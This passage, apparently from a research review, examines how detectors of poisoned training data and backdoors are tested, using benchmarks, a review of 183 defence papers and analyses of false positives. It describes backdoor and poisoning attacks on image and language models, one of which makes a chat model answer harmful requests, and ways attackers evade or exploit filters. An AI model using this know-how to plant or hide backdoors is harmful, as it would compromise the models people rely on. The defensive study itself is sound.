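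Researchers who design an attack and also choose the filters have the opposite conflict of interest. Draganov and colleagues had more to gain from filters that failed, so their control attacks are an important safeguard. Davies and colleagues had the same conflict with the monitor they built, but they adjusted its instructions to maximise its accuracy on several datasets before using it. Even so, people who wanted the filters to succeed might have thought of other methods, such as the dataset-level embeddings that later revealed the hidden topics.

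The designers could sensibly run the first attack and release their code, the poisoned data and the scores from each stage. A second team with no stake in the result could then have a fixed amount of time to improve the attack, and report its failed attempts as well as its best one. For oracle tests, the second team should try to improve the filter instead. If there is no second team, the designers can at least state how long they spent on the attack and which ideas they tried.

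They can also check that the attack does what they intended. Mohanty and colleagues wouldn't report a success rate for their adaptive attack until every planted document had scored below the first stage's threshold. A similar check in the summarisation study would have been to measure the poison's influence again after training, to see whether it was still evenly spread.

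## Common benchmarks and a review of 183 defence papers

Most detector designers don't have a second team to attack their work, so they borrow attacks from earlier papers, often through a benchmark, which is a shared collection of datasets, attacks and test conditions. Borrowing saves effort and lets readers compare detectors, but a flaw in a borrowed attack affects every test that uses it.

### Attacks that depended on their original settings

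*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) re-ran four well-known clean-label attacks on image classifiers. Feature Collision and Convex Polytope are meant to get one chosen image misclassified. Clean-Label Backdoor and Hidden Trigger Backdoor plant a backdoor triggered by a small patch.

The original papers tested these attacks under very different conditions. Only one used data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), which is standard practice. Only one trained networks from scratch. Two used a training procedure called Adam, although most practitioners trained such networks with another, SGD. Two papers included tests that limited the change to each pixel to 8 of 255 brightness levels, one allowed changes of up to 25.5 levels, and one set no limit.

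Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced each attack roughly as its own paper had tested it, then changed one aspect of the test at a time. The 2020 preprint of their study gives these success rates, each from 100 trials:

| Change to the original test | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
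| Standard image processing, augmentation and SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Defender uses a ResNet-18 network | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixels change by at most 8 levels | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network first trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Attacker doesn't know the network | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

(Two figures match the first row because the original test already met the condition: Convex Polytope's used a ResNet-18, and Clean-Label Backdoor's used a network the attacker didn't know.)

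Ordinary training practice weakened all four attacks. With augmentation, Convex Polytope succeeded 37% of the time when the defender trained with Adam but only 12% with SGD. Feature Collision did slightly better with SGD than with Adam, so the choice of SGD doesn't explain its decline. It succeeded only 7% of the time when the defender's system was given a mirror image of the chosen picture. That would be a serious problem for an attacker who wants a real car misclassified and can't predict the exact photograph.

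Dataset size affected the attacks' success rates even when the share of poisoned data stayed the same. With 1% of the data poisoned, increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images lowered Convex Polytope's success rate from 100% to 26% and raised Clean-Label Backdoor's from 6% to 92%. Two researchers using the same 1% budget, one with a small dataset and one with a large dataset, would therefore disagree about which attack is more dangerous.

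### A standard test

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set common conditions. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 levels, and every attack gets the same randomly chosen targets and starting images. In one test, the defender takes a network trained on clean CIFAR-100 images and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of which are poisoned. In another test, the defender trains a network from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of which are poisoned.

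In the first test, a newer attack called Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85.0% of the time when the attacker had the defender's pre-trained network and 8.5% of the time when the defender used a different one. In the second test, the attacker had a ResNet-18 network. Witches' Brew succeeded 45% of the time on that type of network, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. The other five attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on average.

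The figures for unfamiliar networks are low partly because the attackers had done little to prepare for them. In a further experiment with 250 poisoned images, Feature Collision succeeded on unfamiliar networks 17% of the time when the attacker designed the poison for one network, and 69% of the time when the attacker designed it for several at once. A defender who relies on the 17% figure is assuming that the attacker will design the poison for only one network.

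### How exaggerated attacks distort tests of detectors

An attack that works only under its original paper's conditions can make a useless detector look effective. Suppose a developer reads that Clean-Label Backdoor succeeds 86% of the time, runs a detector, trains a network with ordinary augmentation, and measures a 1% success rate. The attack would have succeeded only about 1% of the time without the detector, so the detector may have contributed nothing. The developer could find this out by training on the same poisoned data without the filter.

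Exaggerated attacks can also be unusually easy to detect. Without a limit on pixel changes, Feature Collision made a picture of a cat unrecognisable. When changes were limited to 8 levels, the images looked more natural but the attack rarely worked. A detection rate measured on the distorted images is therefore poor evidence of how well a detector would catch subtle poison that works.

Tests can also underrate a detector. Many detectors look for the effect that poison has on a network. If the poison has no effect, they may miss it and get a low detection rate, even though leaving it in would do no harm.

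### BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an enlarged version of a benchmark first published in 2022. The software includes 20 attacks and 32 defences, among them Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE. Researchers can download poisoned datasets and backdoored models, so two teams can test detectors on the same poisoned data.

For the 2024 paper, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences, using four datasets, four types of network and five poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. They report results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations.

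BackdoorBench's attacks include Adap-Blend, which Qi and colleagues designed to defeat detectors that look for clusters. But the benchmark doesn't retune Adap-Blend for each network or defence, so it is a static attack in most of these tests.

Attack success usually rose with the poison rate against several defences that filter training examples, but against defences that fine-tune the finished model on clean data, it rose at first and then fell sharply. A comparison at a 1% poison rate could therefore favour one type of defence, and a comparison at 10% could favour the other.

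This is compatible with Qi and colleagues' finding that larger amounts of poison are easier to detect, because a filter can catch a larger share of the poison and still leave more of it behind. Removing 90% of 50 poisoned images leaves five, while removing 98% of 5,000 leaves 100. Very high poisoning rates also break some filters' assumptions. At a rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, a typical dirty-label attack adds about 5,000 images to a class that has 5,000 clean ones, so a filter that discards the smaller group can't rely on size to identify the poison.

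BackdoorBench also uses a summary score, the defence effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{clean}})+1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the fall in attack success and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so readers might mistake it for half-effective. If an attack succeeds only 20% of the time without a defence, even a perfect defence scores 0.6. The average score over many attacks therefore depends partly on how well they work without a defence. None of the benchmark's five measures counts the clean examples that a filter discards.

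### Benchmarks for language models

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar collection for models that write text. It has seven defences and eight attacks, five of which poison fine-tuning data. It first appeared in August 2024, and its latest version dates from May 2025.

Six of the seven defences change the model or the way it generates text, and the seventh uses a language model to spot prompts that contain a trigger. None of them filters the training data. The main experiments include no attack tuned to a defence. A detector's designers could reuse the poisoned datasets, but they could learn almost nothing about filters from the published results.

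An apparent error in *BackdoorLLM*'s undefended baseline also makes five defences look more effective than they were. For a backdoor that makes Llama-2-7B-Chat answer harmful requests, the paper lists average attack success of 96.1% without a defence and between 83% and 86% with these defences. But the five undefended results behind the 96.1% average are identical, to two decimal places, to those for a different task, sentiment classification. The undefended results given elsewhere in the paper for harmful requests average 84.2%, and compared with that figure, the five defences made practically no difference. Only a sixth, CleanGen, clearly helped, reducing attack success to 42.2%.

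Other collections cover neighbouring problems. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) names OpenBackdoor as a unified benchmark for text backdoors, and *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers models that generate images. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) provide about 800 backdoored language models. The defender has the model but not its training data and must work out the trigger, so the benchmark doesn't test filters. Still, they train a matching clean model for every configuration, which is good practice for any study of false alarms.

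*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studies poison that needs no trigger. The attacker adds ten examples to 1,000 clean ones so that the fine-tuned model inserts a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever it does a particular task, such as writing a poem. The paper leaves tests of defences to future work. Its attack results show that text poisoning depends on training settings as much as image poisoning does. The attack succeeded 43.1% of the time on average when the defender trained a small add-on to the model, and 4.7% when the defender updated all the model's parameters. A tester who switched training methods while adding a filter could easily, and wrongly, credit the filter with the difference.

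### Why a fixed list is only a minimum

Testing detectors against a fixed list of attacks makes their results comparable. A detector that fails needs no further testing, but passing is much weaker evidence because the designers could study the list beforehand. Adding newer attacks helps for a while, until designers can study those too.

An average over many attacks can hide one that the detector fails to stop. Suppose detector A limits attack success to 1% for nineteen attacks but leaves it at 95% for the twentieth, while detector B limits it to 8% for all twenty. A has the better average (5.7% against 8%), but an attacker who reads the results will choose the twentieth attack, and B is much safer against that attacker. A leaderboard should therefore show each detector's worst result as well as its average.

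### What 183 papers tested

In a November 2025 paper, Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers published since 2018 to see how researchers test backdoor defences. All but two came from nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI. The other two covered popular defences and were published elsewhere.

| Feature of the evaluation | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Considers an adaptive attacker | 58% |
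| Uses MNIST or CIFAR-10 | 73% |
| Uses ImageNet-1K, a large set of photographs | About 20% |
| Reports running time | About 5% |
| Measures how well the attack hides | 5% (9 papers) |
| Provides source code | About 80% |

The review's conclusion states that 73% of defences use *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but its introduction omits "only". The introduction's version is more plausible, because the review also finds that most defences are tested on three datasets.

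The most common poison rates were 1% and 5%. Most papers tested between one and five attacks, usually ones with visible triggers and changed labels. The two most popular attacks, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017, but age alone doesn't make an attack easy to defend against. Wu and colleagues found that most defences handled BadNets well but that Blended was still difficult for most of them.

Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know about them, which seems to conflict with their finding that 58% of papers include an adaptive attacker. The figure is best understood as the share of papers with any adaptive test, good or bad, because the reviewers didn't repeat the tests or grade them. It is therefore an upper limit on the share with a convincing adaptive test. The true share could be far lower, since many adaptive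 tests of defences against adversarial examples turned out to be too weak. About 77 of the 183 papers in the review didn't include an adaptive attacker at all.

The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Only 48 of the papers came from security conferences, so the difference amounts to about six papers.

These figures cover every kind of backdoor defence, with no separate count for poisoned-data detectors. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a trained model, 33% work during training and fewer than 5% work before training. Abad and colleagues classify Spectral Signatures as a during-training defence because it has to train a network before it can score the data.

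### The same defences in new settings

Abad and colleagues also ran 16 defences against five existing attacks, on four types of network and the datasets MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. They included runs with no poison. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing. They didn't tune any attack to a defence, so these are static tests.

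Three of the defences choose which training examples to keep: Spectral Signatures, META-SIFT, and a method called Incompatibility Clustering. On CIFAR-100, they produced these averages:

| Filter and measure | No poison | 0.5% poison | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures: attack success | 0.6% | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Spectral Signatures: clean accuracy | 69.1% | 53.6% | 57.9% | 55.0% | 46.5% |
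| Incompatibility Clustering: attack success | 0.6% | 55.9% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 95.1% |
| Incompatibility Clustering: clean accuracy | 69.2% | 69.2% | 68.5% | 66.7% | 63.9% |
| META-SIFT: attack success | 0.4% | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| META-SIFT: clean accuracy | 12.6% | 12.6% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 9.1% |

With no defence, attack success on CIFAR-100 averaged about 74% across the attacks and networks. It averaged about 70% with Spectral Signatures and 74% with Incompatibility Clustering over the four poison rates. The comparison is rough because some runs failed and one attack used fewer poison rates, but neither filter seems to have reduced attack success much.

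In the column for unpoisoned data, networks trained without a defence had an average accuracy of about 80%. The first two filters lowered this by roughly 11 percentage points. Some defences that aren't filters did worse, and one called AIBD left an accuracy of 3.6%. Most of the 183 papers don't discuss what their defence does when there is no attack.

On ImageNet-1K, most of the defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. With Spectral Signatures, accuracy was between 14% and 16% on poisoned data and 0.1% on unpoisoned data, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Several methods, including Incompatibility Clustering, didn't finish within ten hours.

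META-SIFT was the only defence that scaled to ImageNet, with about 71% accuracy and attack success of at most 1.4%. This is surprising given its poor results on CIFAR-100, where the small clean subset it selects may have been far too little for a network to learn 100 classes from scratch. If the ImageNet networks started with pre-trained weights, they would have needed much less data, and the good result might be due more to the weights than to the filter.

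The ImageNet results also show that the attack success rate means little when a model is broken. Neural Attention Distillation, one of the defences, produced models with 0.1% accuracy and a 50% attack success rate even without poisoned data. These models had probably learned to give every image the same label, which in some cases was the attacker's. If it had always been a different label, the attack success rate would have been 0% and the models would have seemed secure.

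A filter's running time affects how thoroughly it can be tested against adaptive attacks, as well as how much it costs to run. If each run takes ten hours, a hundred attempts to tune poison against the filter take about six weeks, so a slow filter may pass a test only because the testers ran out of time.

### How much results vary between runs

Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences tested. If two defences are compared using a single run of each, one could easily look better by chance.

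Wu and colleagues identify the attacker's random choice of images to poison as a source of variation besides the training seed. The choice made a clear difference at a poison rate of 1% but little at 10%, so tests at low poison rates need more repetition.

When an attack targets one image, each training run ends in either success or failure. Schwarzschild and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with the standard error

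$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $p$ is the share of successful trials and $N$ is the number of trials. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten trials, 9 with 30 and 5 with 100. The original papers on Hidden Trigger Backdoor, Feature Collision and Convex Polytope had used 10, 30 and 50 trials. Even 100 may not be enough to compare two filters. If attack success is 60% with one and 70% with the other, the difference is only about one and a half standard errors.

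An average can also hide the result a defender cares about most. Suppose a filter reduces attack success to zero in nine runs but leaves it at 95% in the tenth. The average of 9.5% sounds like a weak backdoor, but the defender will probably train the model only once, with a one-in-ten chance of getting a backdoor that nearly always works. Reports should therefore show the individual runs, or at least the spread.

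### Are default settings fair?

Abad and colleagues ran each defence with the default settings in its published code. They argue that this is the only fair and realistic choice, but acknowledge that it probably understates what several of the defences can do.

There are good reasons to test filters with their default settings. A real defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so tuning a filter to stop a particular attack relies on information the defender wouldn't have. Many papers also give no method for choosing settings in an unfamiliar situation, which leaves users with the defaults.

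But some settings don't depend on the attack. A competent defender would adjust a filter to the number of classes and the size of the dataset, and would notice if the resulting model did no better than guessing, then either fix the settings or give up on the filter. The collapse of accuracy on ImageNet-1K is therefore fairly weak evidence against the methods themselves. High attack success is more worrying because the user can't see it. A defender who ran Incompatibility Clustering on CIFAR-100 data with 5% poison would have got a model with 67% accuracy and no obvious sign that the backdoor still worked.

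Even that result may depend on the settings. Spectral Signatures, for instance, removes more examples the more poison the user expects. A default suited to a 1% poison rate would leave most of the poison in place at 20%. A fairer test would have each defence's developers put the same effort into tuning it on clean data and a few known attacks, and would then measure it on attacks they hadn't used. That would show what a careful defender could achieve without knowing the attack in advance.

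### Recommendations for testing detectors

Abad and colleagues make eleven recommendations and add a short set of guidelines. The following apply most directly to poisoned-data detectors:

- Publish the code.
- Choose varied datasets, networks and attacks instead of many similar ones. Include attacks that hide in different ways, such as in the pixels or in the network's representations.
- Test simple attacks as well as difficult ones. Incompatibility Clustering left BadNets, one of the simplest, with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.
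- Always include an adaptive attacker.
- Run the detector on unpoisoned data and report the model's accuracy.
- Report running time next to the time for training without the detector, on the same hardware.
- Tune and check the detector on several datasets, and give competing detectors the same amount of tuning.
- Repeat the runs and report the spread as well as the average.

They also call for a public list of baseline results, so that researchers don't have to keep repeating experiments that take a lot of computing time. This would leave more time for adaptive attacks, provided that researchers didn't treat the list as a substitute for running them.

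The recommendations don't specify how strong an adaptive attack has to be. The checks developed for adversarial examples would help to fill that gap.

They don't set a poison rate either, and the usual 1% and 5% may be unrealistic for large datasets. Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at the first 100 Google Images results for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and found that no website supplied more than 14 of them. They also point out that in a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, an attacker who poisons a tenth of one class controls only 0.01% of the images, which is a hundredth of the amount used in tests at 1%.

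## What filtering costs when most or all of the data is clean

If an attacker controls only 0.01% of a dataset, or nobody has attacked it at all, a filter may affect clean data much more than poison. Even a 1% false-positive rate can affect many clean examples because it applies to nearly the whole dataset, while the detection rate applies only to the few poisoned examples.

### Why most removals can be mistakes

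The share of removed examples that really are poisoned is called the filter's precision. If $p$ is the poisoned share of the whole dataset, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose a dataset has a million examples, 1,000 of them poisoned, and a filter has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It removes 950 poisoned examples and 1% of the 999,000 clean ones, which is 9,990. Only 8.7% of its removals are correct. The table shows how this changes with the filter and the amount of poison:

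| Poisoned examples per million | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Poisoned removed | Clean removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0 | – | 1% | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |

Perfect detection hardly improves precision, but lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises it to nearly half. As a rule of thumb, most removed examples are clean when the false-positive rate is higher than the poisoned share. The fourth row is realistic, because Huang and colleagues note that poisoning 0.01% of the data can be enough to plant a backdoor in CLIP.

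Low precision matters less if the defender simply deletes whatever the filter flags, since that still removes only 1% of the clean data. It matters more if people have to check the flagged examples. In the first row, they would look at more than ten clean examples for each poisoned one, and might not recognise the poison. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels. Precision also matters if the defender penalises whoever supplied the flagged data, or trains the model to unlearn it.

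### How an attacker can compensate for the filter

Suppose an attack works if $m$ poisoned examples survive, and the filter catches each one independently with probability $r$. An attacker who wants $m$ survivors on average has to insert

$$n=\frac{m}{1-r}$$

If $m$ is 250, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attacker must insert 5,000 examples for an average of 250 to survive a 95% detection rate, and 25,000 for a 99% rate. At the 95% rate, inserting 5,000 gives only about an even chance that at least 250 survive, but inserting 5,700 raises the chance to about 98%.

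The formula lets a defender weigh the extra poison an attacker would need against the clean data the filter would remove. Suppose that loosening the threshold raises detection from 95% to 99% and false positives from 1% to 5%. The attacker then needs five times as much poison, and the defender loses another 4% of the clean data. Whether that is a good trade depends on how hard the extra poison is to plant.

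The formula assumes that $m$ doesn't grow with the dataset, that the detection rate stays the same as the attacker adds poison, and that the filter's decisions on different examples are independent. All three assumptions can be wrong. For example, the filter is likely to keep or remove near-copies together, so an attacker who uses them may lose all of the poison or none of it.

The assumption of a constant detection rate clearly fails for TraceGuard, the detector for captioned images by Li and colleagues. When they tested it against an attack called BadCLIP++, it caught all of the poison at a poisoning rate of 20%. At each of the four lower rates they tested between zero and 5%, it removed 10% of the data and caught none of the poison. With another attack, detection instead fell from 100% at 10% poison to 3.4% at 20%. An attacker who knew this would choose an amount of poison that the filter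 misses, instead of inserting more and losing some to the filter.

The sample of data also seems to matter. In the main experiment, TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ poison when the poison made up only about 0.3% of the data, judging by the published removal rates. Even then, about 94% of the examples TraceGuard removed were clean.

### Filters that remove a fixed quota

The filters that Koh and colleagues attacked always discard 5% of each class, and the attacker added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. With 10,000 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones, the filter removes 515 examples. Even if those include all 300 poisoned ones, the other 215 are clean, so the filter discards at least 2.15% of the clean data. Without an attack, it discards 5% of the clean data.

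A quota for each class can also be too small for one class and too large for another. Suppose the 10,000 clean examples are split equally between two classes and all 300 poisoned examples are in one of them. The filter can remove only 265 examples from that class, so at least 35 poisoned ones survive. It also removes 250 examples from the other class, all of them clean.

Qi and colleagues ran four detectors on CIFAR-10 without any poison and retrained the network on what was left:

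| Detector | Clean images removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 92.0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 15.0% | 90.9% |
| SPECTRE | 1.5% | 91.6% |
| Activation Clustering | 0.0% | 92.0% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 92.0% |

The tenfold difference between Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE comes from the number of classes they filter. Both remove 1.5 times as many images as the defender expects to be poisoned, but Spectral Signatures removes that number from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, while SPECTRE removes it only from the most suspicious class. The difference therefore doesn't mean that SPECTRE is ten times better at recognising clean images. Both results are what these rules would produce if the defender expected 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the dataset.

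The rule for Spectral Signatures removes a larger share of clean images as the number of classes grows. In tests with 0.3% poison, it removed about 4.4% of the clean images in CIFAR-10 but 17.8% in the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, which has 43 classes. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, a defender who expected 1% poison would have to remove 15 times as many images from each class as the class contains. If Abad and colleagues used the same rule, this could explain why their Spectral Signatures models did no better than guessing on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K.

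Activation Clustering and SCAn can leave a class untouched if nothing in it looks suspicious, which is an advantage on clean data. But their perfect scores here may not hold elsewhere. On GTSRB, Activation Clustering discarded 3.0% of the clean images during one attack and caught none of the poison.

### When the same data looks suspicious in different company

TraceGuard adjusts how much it removes to each dataset, so it might be expected to remove nothing from a clean one. However, it chooses from a fixed list of fractions and, if none of them stands out, starts with the smallest. Li and colleagues tested it on three clean collections of captioned images and on a mixture of four collections in equal amounts:

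| Source | Removed when filtered alone | Removed from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.00% | 41.42% |
| COCO training set | 10.00% | 7.07% |
| COCO validation set | 5.01% | 5.73% |
| CIRR | Not tested | 25.77% |
| Whole mixture | – | 20.00% |

TraceGuard removed about eight times as large a share of CC3M's examples from the mixture as it did from CC3M alone. One likely reason is that it compares each example with its neighbours in the dataset. CC3M's captions come from the web, while people wrote COCO's specifically to describe the pictures, so an ordinary web caption may look odd among COCO's. A threshold that works well on one source can therefore work poorly after the defender adds another.

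Filtering also changed the mix of data sources. CC3M's share of the examples fell from 25% to about 18%, while the COCO validation set's share rose from 25% to about 29%. As an unintended result, a model trained on the filtered data would see proportionally less web data.

A dataset assumed to be clean may already contain something harmful. Huang and colleagues found an unintentional backdoor in the original CC3M data, and a widely used public model had learned it. Some removals in a no-attack run could therefore be correct, and testers should look at a sample of them. But harmful data already in the set can hardly explain the removal of 41% of CC3M.

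The share of clean examples removed also depends on which public model computes the features. Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard with several models on a dataset poisoned by the Shadowcast attack. With two of them it caught all the poison, but it removed 7.4% of the clean examples with one and 49.9% with the other.

### How verified examples affect the losses

A defender who can check a few examples carefully may be able to avoid many false alarms. Han and colleagues' detector, SAGE, uses a small set that an expert has verified as either clean or poisoned. In the default setting for CIFAR-10, the set contains two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. SAGE then scores every other image $i$ by its similarity to the verified images $j$:

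$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes images that score 0.5 or more.

SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 of the 49,500 clean images when Han and colleagues chose its clean examples to cover every class equally, and about 1,500 to 2,200 (up to 4.4%) when they chose the examples at random. The totals in their main results imply somewhat higher losses for the balanced version, roughly 270 to 510, but the gap between the two methods is still large. These runs all contained 500 poisoned images, so they don't show how many clean images SAGE would remove without an attack.

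Random sampling probably does badly because it misses some classes. If a defender draws 20 images at random from ten equal classes, on average 1.2 classes will have no example. Images from a missing class have no close clean match, so a verified poisoned image may be their nearest match. Smaller groups are more likely to be missed. A group that makes up 1% of the data has an 82% chance of being absent from a random sample of 20, and balancing the sample by class won't help if the group is a minority within its class.

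In principle, SAGE should remove nothing from a completely clean dataset. The expert would find no poisoned examples, so every $g_j$ and every score would be zero. When poisoned examples do exist, the difficulty is finding them. An expert has to inspect about 200 random images to find two poisoned ones if 1% of the data is poisoned, and about 20,000 if the share is 0.01%. An expert who missed 86% of the poison would need to inspect about seven times as many. Wrongly verifying a clean image as poisoned would also do harm, because SAGE would then give higher scores to everything that resembles it.

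### Who loses data

Many filters look for unusual examples, and examples from small groups are often unusual, so a low overall false-positive rate can hide heavy losses in those groups. Suppose 5,000 of a million clean examples are in a minority dialect, and a filter removes half of those but only 0.75% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is about 1%. If the test data had the same proportions, the retrained model could fail on every input in that dialect and its overall accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point.

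Li and colleagues acknowledge that harmless but rare examples can get extreme scores, and that unequal removal can change the make-up of the data. They also tested whether unusual examples were removed more often. In CC3M, TraceGuard removed 43.5% of the clean examples that ranked in the most suspicious tenth on at least three of its six measures, but only 2.8% of those that ranked there on none. The pattern reversed in the COCO validation set, where it removed 2.8% of the first group and 5.5% of the second. Rare examples are therefore at risk, but a tester can't predict who will lose data just from which examples look unusual.

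Measuring losses by source is a useful start, but a single source may contain many languages, topics and kinds of people. The quality filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed most pages with ordinary comments, and a breakdown by website might not have revealed that the losses were concentrated in one kind of writing. Testers can label a sample of clean examples by language, dialect or topic before filtering and compare the removal rates. They need enough examples from each group, because a filter could remove 10% of a group's data without removing any of the group's examples if the sample has only 20 of them.

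### Does redundancy make the losses harmless?

The best argument for tolerating false positives is that large datasets contain redundant information. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for a detector that screens the documents a language model looks up to answer questions, but the same reasoning applies to training data. The detector links documents that are unusually similar and removes every group of three or more that are all linked to one another, because attackers often plant several similar documents for the same question.

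On Natural Questions, a collection of 2.68 million genuine documents, the false-positive rate was 1.8%. At that rate, the filter removes about 48,000 genuine documents to catch roughly 450 of 500 planted ones, a precision of under 1%. Filtering still had little effect on performance for 500 questions unrelated to the attack. The system found a relevant document 52.2% of the time with and without filtering, and a measure of answer quality fell from 79.6 to 79.0. Jin and colleagues attribute this small effect to redundancy.

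The test is too weak to establish that redundancy among documents protects the success rate. Without redundancy, each question would depend on one document. If the filter were as likely to remove that document as any other, losing 1.8% of the documents would reduce the success rate from 52.2% to about 51.3%, or by roughly five questions. On another collection, FEVER, the filter removed 3.4% of the genuine documents and the success rate fell from 72.8% to 71.4%, compared with about 70.3% expected without redundancy. The results are consistent with some redundancy, but also with the simpler explanation that most questions never needed the missing documents.

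Jin and colleagues recognised the problem and added a harder test, with questions written from documents that detectors had wrongly removed. The idea is right, but they drew the documents from the combined mistakes of three detectors, including CleanBase. On Natural Questions, one of the other two wrongly flagged 35.9% of the genuine documents, so in a random draw from the combined mistakes, at most about 25 of the 500 questions would concern documents that CleanBase had removed. A better test would use only CleanBase's mistakes and compare the answers before and after filtering.

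Redundancy may not always protect the data in this case, because CleanBase removes every document in a suspicious group instead of keeping one copy. A fact that appears only in three very similar documents would be lost if CleanBase flagged them as a group.

A model may need many examples to learn a fact that a search system could retrieve from a single surviving copy. Common classes can probably lose some examples without much harm. Qi and colleagues' network lost only 1.1 percentage points of accuracy after Spectral Signatures removed 15% of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. In the review by Abad and colleagues, two filters lowered accuracy by about 11 points on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, which has 500 per class. The studies differ in other ways, but filtering would plausibly do more damage where there was less data to begin with. Redundancy varies between groups in the data,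 so a good average result doesn't show that small groups can withstand the same losses.

### Attackers who want false alarms

The false positives discussed so far are accidental, but an attacker may want to cause them. A defender who sees too many false alarms may loosen the threshold or switch the filter off. An attacker might also want the filter to remove a competitor's data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that poisoning 1% of a safety classifier's training data could make it flag up to 100% of the harmless inputs the attacker had targeted.

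That system screens requests to a language model, not training data. But many poison filters also learn what is suspicious from data an attacker can influence, so they may have a similar weakness. Some attacks designed to hide poison already make filters discard more clean data as a side effect. When Li and colleagues adapted the images in one attack to evade TraceGuard, its detection rate fell from 100% to 16.9% and its false-positive rate rose from 5.3% to 14.9%. An attack designed to cause false alarms could presumably do more harm.

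A fixed quota has the advantage of limiting how much data an attacker can make the defender throw away. A filter that chooses its own removal rate needs a separate limit. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a quarter of the data was poisoned, and TraceGuard caught all the poison only by removing half the dataset, including a third of the clean examples. A limit would have saved clean data but might have left enough poison for the attack to work. A defender could instead stop and investigate whenever a filter flags much more data for removal than it did in earlier, trusted data.

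Testers can measure this risk by changing the attacker's goal. They choose a group of clean examples, give the attacker a poison budget, and ask the attacker to get as many of those examples removed as possible. They then report the false-positive rate for the chosen group as well as for the whole dataset, since an attack on a small group may hardly change the overall rate.

### What to report

A single detection rate at a false-positive rate of 5% is of little use for judging a filter on a large dataset. Testers should plot detection against false positives, with a logarithmic scale for false positives that extends to 0.1% or lower. The share of poisoned data doesn't affect the curve directly, so readers can calculate precision from the curve and the share they expect. However, the filter may behave differently at different poison budgets, so testers should repeat the curve at several of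 them.

Showing that a filter has a low false-positive rate requires many clean test examples. If a filter flags none of $n$ clean examples, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$ at the usual 95% confidence level. Esfandiari and colleagues reported no false alarms in some tests with 500 clean images, which is consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%. At 0.6%, a filter would wrongly remove 6,000 of a million clean examples. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 clean examples without a false alarm.

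The filter's threshold should come from a rule that a defender could follow without knowing how much poison to expect. Testers can set the threshold on separate clean data, then leave it unchanged while they run the filter on new datasets, including one with no poison and one that combines data from several sources. If the filter needs an estimate of the poison share, testers should report what happens when that estimate is ten times too high or too low.

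Evaluations should report the share of clean data lost from each class and source alongside the average, with each group's size and the retrained model's accuracy on it. A defender can then see whether a 1% loss came from removing a little of every group or nearly all of a small one.

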